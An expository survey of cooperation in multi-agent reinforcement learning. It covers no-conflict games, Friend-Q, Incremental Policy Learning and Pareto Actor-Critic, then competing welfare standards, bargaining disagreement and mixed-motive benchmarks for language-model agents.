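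A shared rule for breaking ties, such as "take the first optimum on the list", would solve the problem if both agents knew the values exactly. With noisy rewards, agent 1 might estimate 10.1 for AA and 9.9 for CC while agent 2 estimates the reverse. Neither agent then sees a tie, so the rule never applies. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002), addressed this combination of several equilibria and independent noise for agents with a shared reward. In their algorithm, agents also consider how the others have been playing, which Friend-Q ignores when it chooses an action.

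### Incremental Policy Learning

Fulda and Ventura also have each agent learn values for joint actions from its own rewards, but the agent chooses its actions at random, according to a set of probabilities. After each step, it compares the reward it has just received with r_max, the highest value in its table. If the reward is lower, the probabilities stay as they are. Otherwise, they change as follows:

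- for the action it took, p ← p + α(1 − p);
- for every other action, p ← p − αp.

Suppose two agents in the penalty game have learned the values, give each of their three actions a probability of 1/3, and use α = 0.1. If they happen to play AA, each raises its probability of A to 0.4 and lowers the other two to 0.3. The chance of AA on the next round rises from 0.11 to 0.16, while the chance of CC falls from 0.11 to 0.09. Mismatches leave the probabilities unchanged, while more successes at AA widen the gap until the agents play AA almost every time.

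This works because, under the strict no-conflict condition, the agents always receive their maximum together, so they all shift towards their parts of the same joint action.

Fulda and Ventura first let the agents act at random until their values had converged, and only then started updating the probabilities. The agents consistently learned to play a coordination equilibrium. In a harder test, two agents learned the values and the probabilities at the same time. Each had five actions, for a total of 25 joint actions. Five of these, chosen at random, gave both agents a reward of 25. The other 20 gave each agent a separate random whole number from 0 to 24. Over 100 trials, the agents did not always receive the maximum reward, and they did better when α was lower.

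This happens because r_max starts out too low. Early on, a reward of 24 may be higher than anything in an agent's table, so the agent shifts towards an action that has not earned 25. If α is 0.9, one such reward raises the action's probability from 0.2 to 0.92. If α is 0.01, the probability rises only to 0.208, and the agent has time to discover the better joint actions.

Fulda and Ventura report that performance fell only gradually even as α approached 1. But in their game, agents can do fairly well without finding the optimum. A joint action that misses it still yields 12 on average, and agents choosing at random throughout would average 14.6 per round. Some of the tests also added random noise to each reward, which can raise a reward of 24 above r_max for one agent but not the other. Fulda and Ventura say the algorithm meets their requirements only when rewards are deterministic and α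 is small enough, although it also performed well outside those limits.

Both Friend-Q and Incremental Policy Learning need to observe the other agents' actions. Fulda and Ventura describe an earlier method by Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller that avoids this by having each agent store the highest reward that each of its own actions has produced. In deterministic tasks, this works as well as storing values for joint actions. It can fail when rewards are random, because a hare that usually gives a reward of 3 but once gave 6 will look better than a stag that always gives 4. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Christianos and colleagues mention, is less extreme. It uses two learning rates, so that results that are worse than expected change the estimates less than results that are better than expected.

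Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that agents can learn with even less information in tasks with many states. Each agent sees only the shared state, its own actions and its own costs. It uses a window of recent results to estimate the lowest cost it could achieve, then aims for that cost. In common-interest games, play eventually settles on a joint policy that is best for every agent, even if their costs differ. The theorem covers only the long run, so it doesn't show that such agents learn quickly enough to be useful.

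### Pareto Actor-Critic

Tables of values become impractical when a task has many states, so Pareto Actor-Critic (Pareto-AC) uses neural networks. One network, the actor, gives the probability of each action. Another, the critic, estimates returns. Training raises the probability of actions whose estimated returns are above average.

Normally, agent i would try to increase its expected return Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where πᵢ is its own policy and π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' current policies. Christianos and colleagues replace π₋ᵢ with π₋ᵢ⁺, the policies that would be best for agent i:

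maximise Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ⁺), where π₋ᵢ⁺ ∈ argmax Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), taken over π₋ᵢ.

In the stag hunt, the new objective gives 4 for hunting the stag and 3 for hunting the hare, whatever the partner does, so a partner who acts randomly no longer makes the hare look better.

The critic estimates a value for each combination of the agent's own action and the others' actions. To judge one of its own actions, the agent goes through every combination of the others' actions and takes the highest value. The critic learns from a similar target,

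r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ′), with the maximum over a₋ᵢ′ only,

where aᵢ′ is the action that agent i's current policy picks next. Friend-Q would maximise over aᵢ′ as well. The critic needs information about all the agents, but only during training. Afterwards, each actor uses only its own observations.

This target assumes perfect help at every future step. In a foraging task, it made the critic's early estimates far too high, and the agents earned lower returns. Christianos and colleagues therefore had the critic add up the actual rewards from several steps before applying the maximum. With two, five or ten steps, the agents earned close to the best possible return. Those rewards depend on what the partners did, so in practice the algorithm relies less on the assumption of perfect help than its objective suggests.

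### What Pareto Actor-Critic achieved

Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto-AC with seven other algorithms, using five training runs for each. PACDCG is their variant of Pareto-AC that needs less computation, and QPLEX is a value decomposition method. MAA2C and MAPPO are actor-critic methods that don't assume helpful partners. The table shows which of these reached an optimum in three matrix games with identical rewards.

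| Algorithm | Climbing, two agents | Climbing, three agents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-AC | yes | yes | yes |
| Friend-Q | yes | yes | no |
| PACDCG | yes | no | yes |
| QPLEX | yes | no | yes |
| MAA2C, MAPPO | no | no | yes |

Pareto-AC's success in the penalty game is surprising because its objective, like Friend-Q's, doesn't break the tie between A and C, which are both worth 10 with a helpful partner. Christianos and colleagues credit the policy network, which lets agents settle on one optimum gradually. Since the agents train on the same rounds of play, small errors in their critics may also lead them to favor the same optimum, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

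The other tasks take place on grids. In Boulder Push, two agents must push a boulder to the edge of an 8×8 grid. Each receives 0.1 when they push together and loses 0.1 when one tries alone. The best joint policy earns each agent 1.35 on average. Pareto-AC achieved higher returns than any other algorithm, although its returns were negative for the first half of training because the agents kept attempting pushes that failed. VDN and QMIX also learned to finish the task, but they miscoordinated more often.

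In the foraging task, all agents receive 1 when enough of them collect the food together, and all lose 0.6 when an attempt fails. Suppose two agents stand next to food that needs both of them. If one tries to collect it while the other picks one of its five actions at random, the expected reward is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.28, so most learners stop trying. With two agents, only Pareto-AC and PACDCG earned significantly more than zero. With three, Pareto-AC earned close to 1, while PACDCG and MAPPO earned about 0.6, probably because they failed whenever the food required all three agents.

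Pareto-AC needs far more computation as the group grows. If each agent has five actions, an agent with one partner compares 5 possibilities for each of its own actions. With nine partners, it compares 5⁹, or nearly two million. PACDCG reduces the computation by approximating the joint value as a sum of terms for single agents and pairs of agents. This is why it failed in the three-agent climbing game, where the reward depends on all three actions at once. PACDCG did learn two StarCraft battles with seven and nine agents, but these tasks have no penalty for failed coordination, and other algorithms could solve them too.

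Even with a critic that needed little compute, the agents would still have to find the good joint actions. Christianos and colleagues estimate that a foraging task with ten agents on a 20×20 grid could have 10²⁶ states, each with about a million joint actions.

All the experiments so far in this comparison used a common reward. The evidence that Pareto-AC works when rewards differ comes from the 21 two-by-two no-conflict games. Pareto-AC and Friend-Q solved all 21 in all five runs, including the three that the standard algorithms (MAA2C and independent Q-learners) failed to solve in some runs. This is a weak test, since every algorithm solved the 15 games with only one equilibrium. The games also don't test Friend-Q's main weakness, because they have no ties and so each has exactly one optimum. Larger experiments with PACDCG can't provide evidence about different rewards either, because the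 algorithm requires a common reward.

### Tests with individual rewards in 2025 and 2026

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test learning algorithms at scale on no-conflict games with individual rewards. The stag hunt remains the usual example, mostly in its two-player form.

In a typical example, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stag hunt that two agents repeat for 20 rounds. Its main objective gives both agents the same reward for sustained stag hunting. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses a two-player matrix game, in which its method consistently reached the stag equilibrium while the standard algorithms tended towards the hare equilibrium. But the method maximises the sum of the agents' values, subject to a limit on how much each agent could gain by switching actions, and doesn't rely on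 the agents having the same best outcome. The paper's larger tasks include competitive games and a shared orchard that greedy agents can exhaust.

In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three algorithms reached the stag equilibrium in all 30 runs, and the others did not reach it consistently. This stag hunt is easier than the usual one because hunting stag together has a payoff of 5 instead of 4. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag and hare therefore both average 2.5, so learners have no initial incentive to choose hare over stag.

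*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a larger test, with many states and individual rewards, but still has only two agents. The agents move around a 9×9 grid, collect resources and then meet to settle their payoffs. Each gets 4 if both choose stag. An agent that chooses hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one that chooses stag alone gets 0. Agents that tolerated risk learned to hunt stags and earned about 60 per episode as a team, while very cautious agents settled on hares and earned about 20.

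*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has ten agents, but they are language models that follow prompts and do not learn by reinforcement. Each chooses between a hare, which always gives a reward of 12, and a stag, which gives 20 if all ten choose it and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected reward should choose the stag only if the chance that all nine others will choose it is above 60%. If the others choose independently and with the same probability, each must choose the stag more than 94% of the time. Ordinary learners that start by choosing at random would have almost no chance of reaching that probability. Once Friend-Q agents had seen the stag hunt succeed, they would compare 20 with 12 and all choose the stag.

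It would also be practical to test Pareto-AC on this game, because nine partners with two actions each have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations of actions. Software is no longer an obstacle either, because Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0*, an update to the code on which Christianos and colleagues built Pareto-AC, added support for individual reward functions.

### When the assumption is false

An agent's assumption about its partners can fail even if they all want the same outcome. A Friend-Q agent that hunts the stag with a partner that always hunts hares earns 0 in every round, although it could earn 2 by hunting hares too. Gonzales and colleagues tested a milder form of this failure by making one partner repeat a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, some of the time. Agents that had learned to hunt stags lost a much larger share of their return than those that had learned to hunt hares. However,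 a pair of stag hunters earned about 60 before the disturbance and a pair of hare hunters about 20, so the stag hunters could lose two-thirds of their return and still earn as much as undisturbed hare hunters.

If the agents want different outcomes, the loss can be much larger. In the two-venue game, agent 1 can get at most 10 at A and 9 at B, so under Friend-Q it goes to A. Agent 2 can get at most 9 at A and 10 at B, so it goes to B. They never meet, and both get 0. If they chose venues at random, each would get 5 on average. More experience would not change their choices, because their values are already correct.

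Pareto-AC's objective leads to the same result, because it gives agent 1 a value of 10 for A and 9 for B even if agent 2 always goes to B. This happens even when the agents barely disagree. If meeting at the other's favourite venue gave a reward of 9.99 instead of 9, each agent would still go to its own favourite and receive 0.

Incremental Policy Learning fails in a different way. Suppose both agents know the values and start by choosing each venue half the time. When they meet at A, agent 1 receives its maximum of 10 and becomes more likely to choose A. Agent 2 receives only 9, so its probabilities don't change. When they meet at B, only agent 2's probabilities change, and it becomes more likely to choose B. If α is small, the agents shift towards their own favourite venues at about the same rate and end up meeting very rarely.

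A high α is better here. At α = 1, the first meeting permanently fixes one agent's choice, while the other keeps choosing at random. They then meet half the time and earn 5 and 4.5. In Fulda and Ventura's test, where the agents agreed on the best joint actions, lower values of α were better.

Ordinary Q-learners would probably do better than all three algorithms in this game. Agent 1 should go to whichever venue agent 2 chooses more than half the time. A small lean towards either venue therefore tends to grow until the agents meet there regularly and earn 9 or 10 each. Averaging over the partner's behaviour, which misleads learners in the stag hunt, helps them here.

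Agent 1 can't discover the conflict from its own rewards. The table compares the two-venue game with a game in which both agents receive agent 1's payoffs.

| Joint action | Agent 1, both games | Agent 2, two-venue game | Agent 2, identical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BB | 9 | 10 | 9 |

When the agents have identical rewards, going to A is the right choice, and two Friend-Q agents would earn 10 each. In the two-venue game, that choice leaves both with nothing, even though agent 1's complete table of values is the same in both cases.

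The agent could notice that it keeps getting 0 when it expects 10, but it wouldn't know why. Friend-Q agents in the penalty game also keep getting less than the 10 they expect, even though their rewards are identical. In a stag hunt, a partner that keeps choosing the hare may want the stag just as much but not expect any help. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs information about the others' rewards, or about how they learn.

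A designer who trains all the agents together usually has every reward function and could check for agreement before choosing one of these algorithms. In a matrix game, the check only requires finding each agent's largest payoffs. In a task with many states, the designer would have to find the best joint policy for each agent separately, which may be as hard as the original problem.

Wrongly assuming agreement doesn't always leave agents worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each Friend-Q agent defects, aiming for a reward of 5. Both get 1, the same reward as at the game's only Nash equilibrium.

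The algorithm of Yongacoglu and colleagues has a safer fallback. It leads to an equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any starting point, some sequence of single-agent best replies ends at an equilibrium. The two-venue game is weakly acyclic because, if the agents are at different venues, either one can join the other. Agents using this algorithm would therefore end up at the same venue, though only one would get its highest payoff.

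## Can agents cooperate when no joint action is best for all of them?

The no-conflict condition requires the agents to have the same best joint actions. It therefore excludes mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook example of cooperation, because each prisoner would do best by defecting while the other cooperates. This is a serious objection to the condition. People who keep an agreement often know that they could do better by breaking it while the other side keeps it, and we ordinarily still say that they are cooperating.

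Fulda and Ventura could reply that their condition has a narrower purpose. They wanted to know when a group of Q-learners will behave optimally, so "optimal" had to mean something definite. Under their general standard, the prisoner's dilemma has no optimal outcome and the two-venue game has two. When the no-conflict condition holds, it is clear what the agents should achieve. On this reading, their theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma.

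Fulda and Ventura's reply protects the theorem, but it leaves open what cooperation would be in the games they set aside as "conflicting interest". They suggest replacing the Q-function in these games with an evaluation function that makes the agents look for a compromise between their preferences, which they describe as converting an adversarial system into a cooperative one. Their example is Hu and Wellman's 2003 algorithm, Nash Q-learning, in which agents try to play a Nash equilibrium instead of maximising their rewards directly. It is a poor example for these two games, because the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, and in the two-venue game the agents would still have to choose between meeting at A and meeting at B. To find a compromise, an evaluation function would need a standard for judging compromises.

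### Rival standards

For both games, the table lists the joint actions that meet the no-conflict condition and those that meet each of three alternatives from the literature. The baseline for mutual gain is 5 for each agent in the two-venue game and 1 for each in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Standard | Two-venue game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best for every agent | none | none |
| Both agents gain on the baseline | AA, BB | AA |
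| Pareto-optimal | AA, BB | AA, AB, BA |
| Highest average reward | AA, BB | AA |

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe problems of cooperation as those in which agents "seek ways to jointly improve their welfare". They consider this problem relatively well defined for any given situation and set of agents. But an improvement has to be measured against a baseline. Their example of drivers on busy roads suggests one possible baseline, since they ask whether some joint policy would be a Pareto improvement on the "typical equilibria from uncoordinated behaviour".

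In the prisoner's dilemma, that baseline is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1, and only mutual cooperation is better for both. The two-venue game has several equilibria, so the baseline depends on which one is typical. If the agents choose venues at random, they get 5 each, and meeting at either venue is better for both. If they already always meet at A, no joint action gives both of them more. By this standard they have nothing left to gain from cooperating, although most people would say they are already cooperating.

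Another possible baseline is the amount each agent can guarantee itself, whatever the other does. This is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the two-venue game it is 5 on average, which an agent secures by going to its favourite venue four times out of nine. By this baseline, two agents that always meet at A are cooperating, because they earn 10 and 9.

The drawback of this baseline is that extortion also counts as a gain for both agents. Suppose agent 1 would have 3 if left alone, but agent 2 can destroy all of it and demands 2 in exchange for not doing so. The most agent 1 can guarantee itself is 0, so if it hands over 2 and keeps 1, both agents gain relative to the baseline. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

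"Joint welfare" could also mean the agents' total payoff instead of each agent's payoff. Under that meaning, moving from AB to AA in the prisoner's dilemma is an improvement because it raises the total from 5 to 6, even though it lowers agent 2's payoff from 5 to 3.

Dubey and Pentland (2021), in *Provably Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, call agents cooperative even when each has its own reward function. They aim to find the Pareto-optimal joint policies, where no change can raise one agent's reward without lowering another's. Their algorithm combines the agents' rewards using randomly drawn weights and learns a joint policy for the combined reward. They prove that the total shortfall from the best achievable result grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per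 episode shrinks towards zero.

Pareto optimality needs no baseline, but it accepts outcomes that few people would call cooperative. If one agent cooperates and the other defects in the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs are 0 and 5, and the outcome is Pareto-optimal. Such outcomes are not rare. Suppose agent 1's payoff has weight w and agent 2's has weight 1 − w. Mutual cooperation has a weighted value of 3, compared with 5w if only agent 1 defects and 5(1 − w) if only agent 2 defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore best only if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the policy with the highest weighted value exploits one of the agents 80% of the time.

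A welfare function combines all the agents' payoffs into one number to maximise. The simplest is the team-average reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average is highest when both agents cooperate, at 3, compared with 2.5 when only one defects. If every agent maximises the average, both the prisoner's dilemma and the two-venue game become common-reward games. The two-venue game still has an equilibrium selection problem, because AA and BB tie at 9.5 and the agents have to go to the same venue.

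*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) takes this approach, treating cooperation among self-interested agents as a requirement for maximising social welfare. But averaging combines payoffs that have no common scale. If we doubled agent 2's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would average 4.5, while the outcome in which agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects would average 5. The second outcome would then count as the cooperative one, even though agent 1 gets nothing from it.

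### Partial altruism

Agents can cooperate without making the group's welfare their only objective. Suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0, each agent cares only about itself, and at α = 1, both maximise the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3 + 3α from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when α is above 2/3. Above that threshold, mutual cooperation is also the best joint action for both agents, so the modified game meets the no-conflict condition.

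In the two-venue game, agent 1 gets 10 + 9α at A and 9 + 10α at B, so it prefers A whenever α is below 1. Agent 2 prefers B over the same range. The agents' interests conflict far less than in the prisoner's dilemma, but altruism removes the conflict only when both agents are completely impartial (α = 1), and then both are indifferent between the venues.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) object to maximising the total payoff because it ignores how the agents share the benefits. Their example is a healthy person who gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger gains more than the donor loses, so the total rises, but most people would think an obligation to donate unfair. They replace payoffs with their logarithms, so that each agent maximises log R₁ + α log R₂, where R₁ is its own payoff and R₂ is the other agent's. At α = 1, this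 is the same as maximising the product of the payoffs, which is smaller when the same total is divided unequally.

They prove that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma once α reaches

(log T − log R) / (log R − log S),

where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and S for cooperating alone. The formula needs positive payoffs, so here we can add 1 to each, which gives T = 6, R = 4 and S = 1. The threshold is then about 0.29. If we add 2 instead, it is about 0.37. A constant that makes no difference to the original agents therefore changes how altruistic they have to be.

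Reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. With 1 added to each payoff and α = 0.5, an agent's modified payoffs are 2.08 for mutual cooperation, 1.79 for defecting alone, 1.04 for mutual defection and 0.90 for cooperating alone. The game is now a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is best for both agents but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and learners could get stuck there.

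### Disagreement over welfare functions

If everyone agrees on a welfare function, agents with different rewards have a shared objective. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that people may reasonably choose different welfare functions. It considers two companies that each train an agent to negotiate for them and deploy it without first agreeing on a standard of fairness. The agents may then fail to cooperate even if both are willing to.

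They define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the agents rank differently. The two-venue game is one, but its symmetry makes it easy to solve. The agents can toss a coin that both can see, go to A on heads and to B on tails, and earn 9.5 each on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, so this is a correlated equilibrium, a stable plan that depends on a shared signal. It is acceptable under any impartial welfare function, meaning one that doesn't depend on which agent is which.

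Asymmetric games are harder. Stastny and colleagues use one in which the agents earn (4, 1) if both choose A, (2, 2) if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The table shows which outcome each of four well-known welfare functions selects if the agents can toss a coin. Gains are relative to the zero each agent gets if they fail to agree.

| Welfare function | Aim | Recommended payoffs |
|---|---|---|
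| Utilitarian | highest total | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | highest gain for the agent that gains least | 2, 2 |
| Nash | highest product of gains | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | same fraction of each agent's largest possible gain | 3, 1.5 |

Choosing between the two fixed options with a fair coin gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either fixed option, and each agent expects three-quarters of its largest possible payoff.

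Welfare functions rule out some Pareto-optimal outcomes. For example, no impartial function would pick (1, 11) over (15, 10). But each function in the table lacks some appealing property. The utilitarian and egalitarian recommendations can change if one agent's payoffs are rescaled. The Nash function can leave an agent worse off when more becomes available to the group, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky recommendation can change when an option that nobody would choose disappears.

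In this game, the disagreement depends on comparing payoffs between agents. Doubling agent 2's payoffs turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (4, 2) and (2, 4). The game is then symmetric, and a coin toss is acceptable under all four functions. The two companies could resolve the disagreement by agreeing that doubling is the right adjustment, but they may not agree, because each adjustment favours one side.

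### What happens when the agents meet

Stastny and colleagues tested two kinds of learner. The first, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), takes into account how its policy updates will affect the other agent's updates. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the other agent, and it switches to punishment when the other agent appears to defect. The welfare function was the agents' total reward in some runs and the total minus a penalty for inequality in others.

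The key comparison is between self-play, where agents trained together play each other, and cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play each other for the first time. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues from March 2021, reports the average payoffs per round for the repeated asymmetric game over 40 training runs.

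| Pairing | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, trained separately, both utilitarian | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, trained separately, both inequality-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, trained separately, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, but different training runs settled on different outcomes, so agents paired from different runs earned about half as much as those trained together. Tit-for-tat agents with the same welfare function did well even when they had not trained together, but those with different welfare functions earned nothing.

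In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, separately trained LOLA agents all cooperated. Mutual cooperation is best there under all four welfare functions in the earlier table, so the agents have nothing to disagree about. This makes cooperation easier in the prisoner's dilemma, even though that game fails the no-conflict condition most clearly. Experiments that use only the prisoner's dilemma and similar games can therefore make cooperation between independently built agents look easier than it is.

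The later paper adds two grid games. In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up and loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. Both do best overall if each collects only its own colour, and separately trained agents typically did this. In the asymmetric version, some coins need both agents at once and benefit one more than the other. The agent that benefits less can also collect coins of its own, which makes the outcome more equal but lowers the total reward.

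Tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook this attempt at fairness for defection and punished it. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0 for a failure to cooperate to 1 for the best result under at least one of the two welfare functions. The score was 0.12 when the first agent was utilitarian and the second inequality-averse, and 0.92 when the roles were reversed. This is probably because each agent insisted on the rule that favoured it in the first case, but was willing to give more than the other expected in the second.

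### Flexibility and its price

Stastny and colleagues also gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent first checks whether its partner is following a different welfare function and, if so, picks again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that no function in the set explains. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the second agent accepted both functions. In the repeated matrix game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

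But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. The 2021 draft describes a simple protocol in which agents announce which welfare functions they accept, and a random draw picks one that both accept. If both agents accept both the utilitarian and the inequality-averse function, agent 1 earns 3 on average and agent 2 earns 1.5. Agent 1 can then get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and agent 2 can get 2 by accepting only the inequality-averse one. If both do this, they get nothing, so the original conflict reappears in the choice of what to announce.

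No policy can avoid this entirely. Suppose agent 1 aims for (4, 1) and agent 2 aims for (2, 2), each using a policy that would form an equilibrium if the other agent aimed for the same outcome. Agent 1 can't earn more than 2 against agent 2's policy, because otherwise it would have a reason to deviate from the (2, 2) equilibrium. For the same reason, agent 2 can't earn more than 1 against agent 1's policy. So they can earn at most (2, 1), unless at least one of them uses a policy that others could exploit.

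These results also assume that each agent knows the other's reward function. Separate companies might not reveal their agents' rewards honestly, because they could gain by misrepresenting them. For the matrix game, Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which agents trained to maximize total reward learned the equal outcome instead, so the results may somewhat overstate how well pairs with the same welfare function do.

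### Learning when to cooperate

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) observes that benchmarks cover mixed-motive games less systematically than fully cooperative or competitive ones. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) ran experiments on an agent that must decide whether a new partner is worth working with.

In the simpler task, two agents move around a grid. If both go to the same corner, each receives 1 if that corner is one of its goals and 0 otherwise. The centre gives 0.2 to an agent that arrives alone. If the agents share some goal corners but not others, the task meets the weak no-conflict condition because at least one corner is best for both, even though each agent also has goals that the other doesn't share. If they share none, no joint action is best for both, and the researchers count going to the centre as the right choice.

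The second task is a version of the foraging task with apples, oranges and plums, so agents may want different fruit. In both tasks, the learner sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals. The researchers' method, GRILL, first trains the learner to pursue each goal by imitating recorded behaviour, then uses reinforcement learning to train it to choose between goals. They compared GRILL with three other methods, using 20 training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per degree of overlap.

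GRILL earned more reward than the other methods overall, and its advantage was clearest in foraging. When the agents shared no goals in the grid task, all methods tended to cooperate too much, and PPO, a standard algorithm, went to the correct tile less than 30% of the time. In foraging, GRILL chose goals that were both rewarding and achievable more than 90% of the time. However, when goals overlapped, it passed up chances to cooperate slightly more often than the other methods did.

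A second version of GRILL also learned to predict the partner's actions. It outperformed the first version by 5.5% when the signal of the partner's goals was clear, 95.2% when it was very noisy, and 142.6% when there was no signal. This fits the earlier finding that an agent can't detect a conflict from its own rewards alone. An agent can partly make up for missing information about its partner's goals by watching what the partner does.

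The researchers' idea of a worthwhile goal leaves out some ways for both agents to gain, because it assumes that a partner will never help with a goal it doesn't share. If two agents with no corners in common met repeatedly, they could both gain by taking turns helping each other. Each would get 1 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.5 instead of the 0.2 available in the centre.

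### Steering agents towards a high total

Lee and colleagues start from a welfare function instead. Phi-Actor-Critic, which they also tested on the stag hunt, is meant to find a correlated equilibrium with a high total reward. In the two-venue game, choosing the venue by a shared coin toss is such an equilibrium.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder. In a single round, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because a prisoner who receives a signal to cooperate always gains by ignoring it. Agents trained with Phi-Actor-Critic nevertheless learned mutual cooperation when they repeated the game for 25 steps. Repetition can support cooperation if agents respond to defection, but Phi-Actor-Critic's training objective also includes the other agent's reward, which alone could explain the result. QMIX, which learns a single value for the whole team, also reached mutual cooperation.

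The table below compares the methods over five runs in the shared orchard, which greedy agents can exhaust. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all agents earn the same. The last column is the total reward multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.3 | 0.26 | 99.4 |
| MAPPO | 116.6 | 0.18 | 95.5 |
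| QMIX | 94.5 | 0.40 | 59.3 |

Phi-Actor-Critic had the highest total, while MAPPO divided a smaller total more equally. Their combined scores are close, given a standard deviation of 7.6 for MAPPO. Which method cooperated better therefore depends on how much one values equality. Stastny and colleagues expect people to differ on this kind of choice.

The same trade-off was larger in a game of tag. The gap between what different agents could gain by switching actions was about 2,192 under MAPPO and 54 under Phi-Actor-Critic. However, Phi-Actor-Critic's average reward was 12.6, compared with 227.7 for MAPPO. Lee and colleagues present the smaller gap as evidence of fairness, but their method is supposed to maximise total reward, and it did much worse than MAPPO on that measure.

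### Mutual gain among language-model agents

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents for cooperative intelligence, which it defines as the ability to achieve mutual gains with many different partners and in many different environments. The tests use Concordia, a simulator in which language-model agents describe in ordinary text what they want to do and a "game master" program decides what happens.

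The test has five types of scenario:

- friends who prefer different pubs but want to go out together, which is close to the two-venue game;
- fruit merchants who haggle over prices;
- workers who decide whether to join a strike;
- villages that negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- a reality show whose contestants play the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and similar games.

In some tests, most of the population were copies of the agent under evaluation. These tests show whether cooperation survives when a few others don't cooperate. In other tests, the agent was a newcomer among agents with a different strategy, which shows whether it can recognise and adopt the habits of an unfamiliar group.

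The results come from a 2024 contest with 25 teams. All used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the program around it. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline designed to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

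These scores don't reflect what current models can do, because far more capable ones have appeared since 2024. Several teams also reported much better results in the practice scenarios than in the 14 the organisers held back, so some agents may have been tailored too closely to the practice set. The contest is more useful here as an example of how to measure cooperation among agents with different interests.

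Its designers decided in advance which strategies in each scenario were cooperative. As Smith and colleagues explain, this avoids the problem of comparing welfare between agents. But it also means that the designers, not the agents, settle any disagreement about what cooperation requires. This leaves out the kind of disagreement that arises in haggling. If a fruit costs the seller 2 and is worth 6 to the buyer, any price in between benefits both. At a price of 3, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 3, and at a price of 5 the gains are reversed, so the two merchants will still disagree about which deal to make.

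### When one agent's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, the agents' payoffs always add up to zero. Zhang and colleagues note that this is the usual model of a fully competitive setting. Matching pennies is a simple example if the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. No outcome is better for both agents than any other.

The other standards work badly in this case. Every outcome of matching pennies is Pareto-optimal, so any behaviour would count as cooperative. The average reward is always zero, so it can't distinguish between outcomes either. If agent 2's payoffs are doubled, the average is highest when agent 2 wins, so agent 1 would have to lose on purpose to "cooperate". The mutual gain standard correctly implies that the agents have nothing to cooperate about in either version, which is a good reason to prefer it as a test of whether cooperation is possible.

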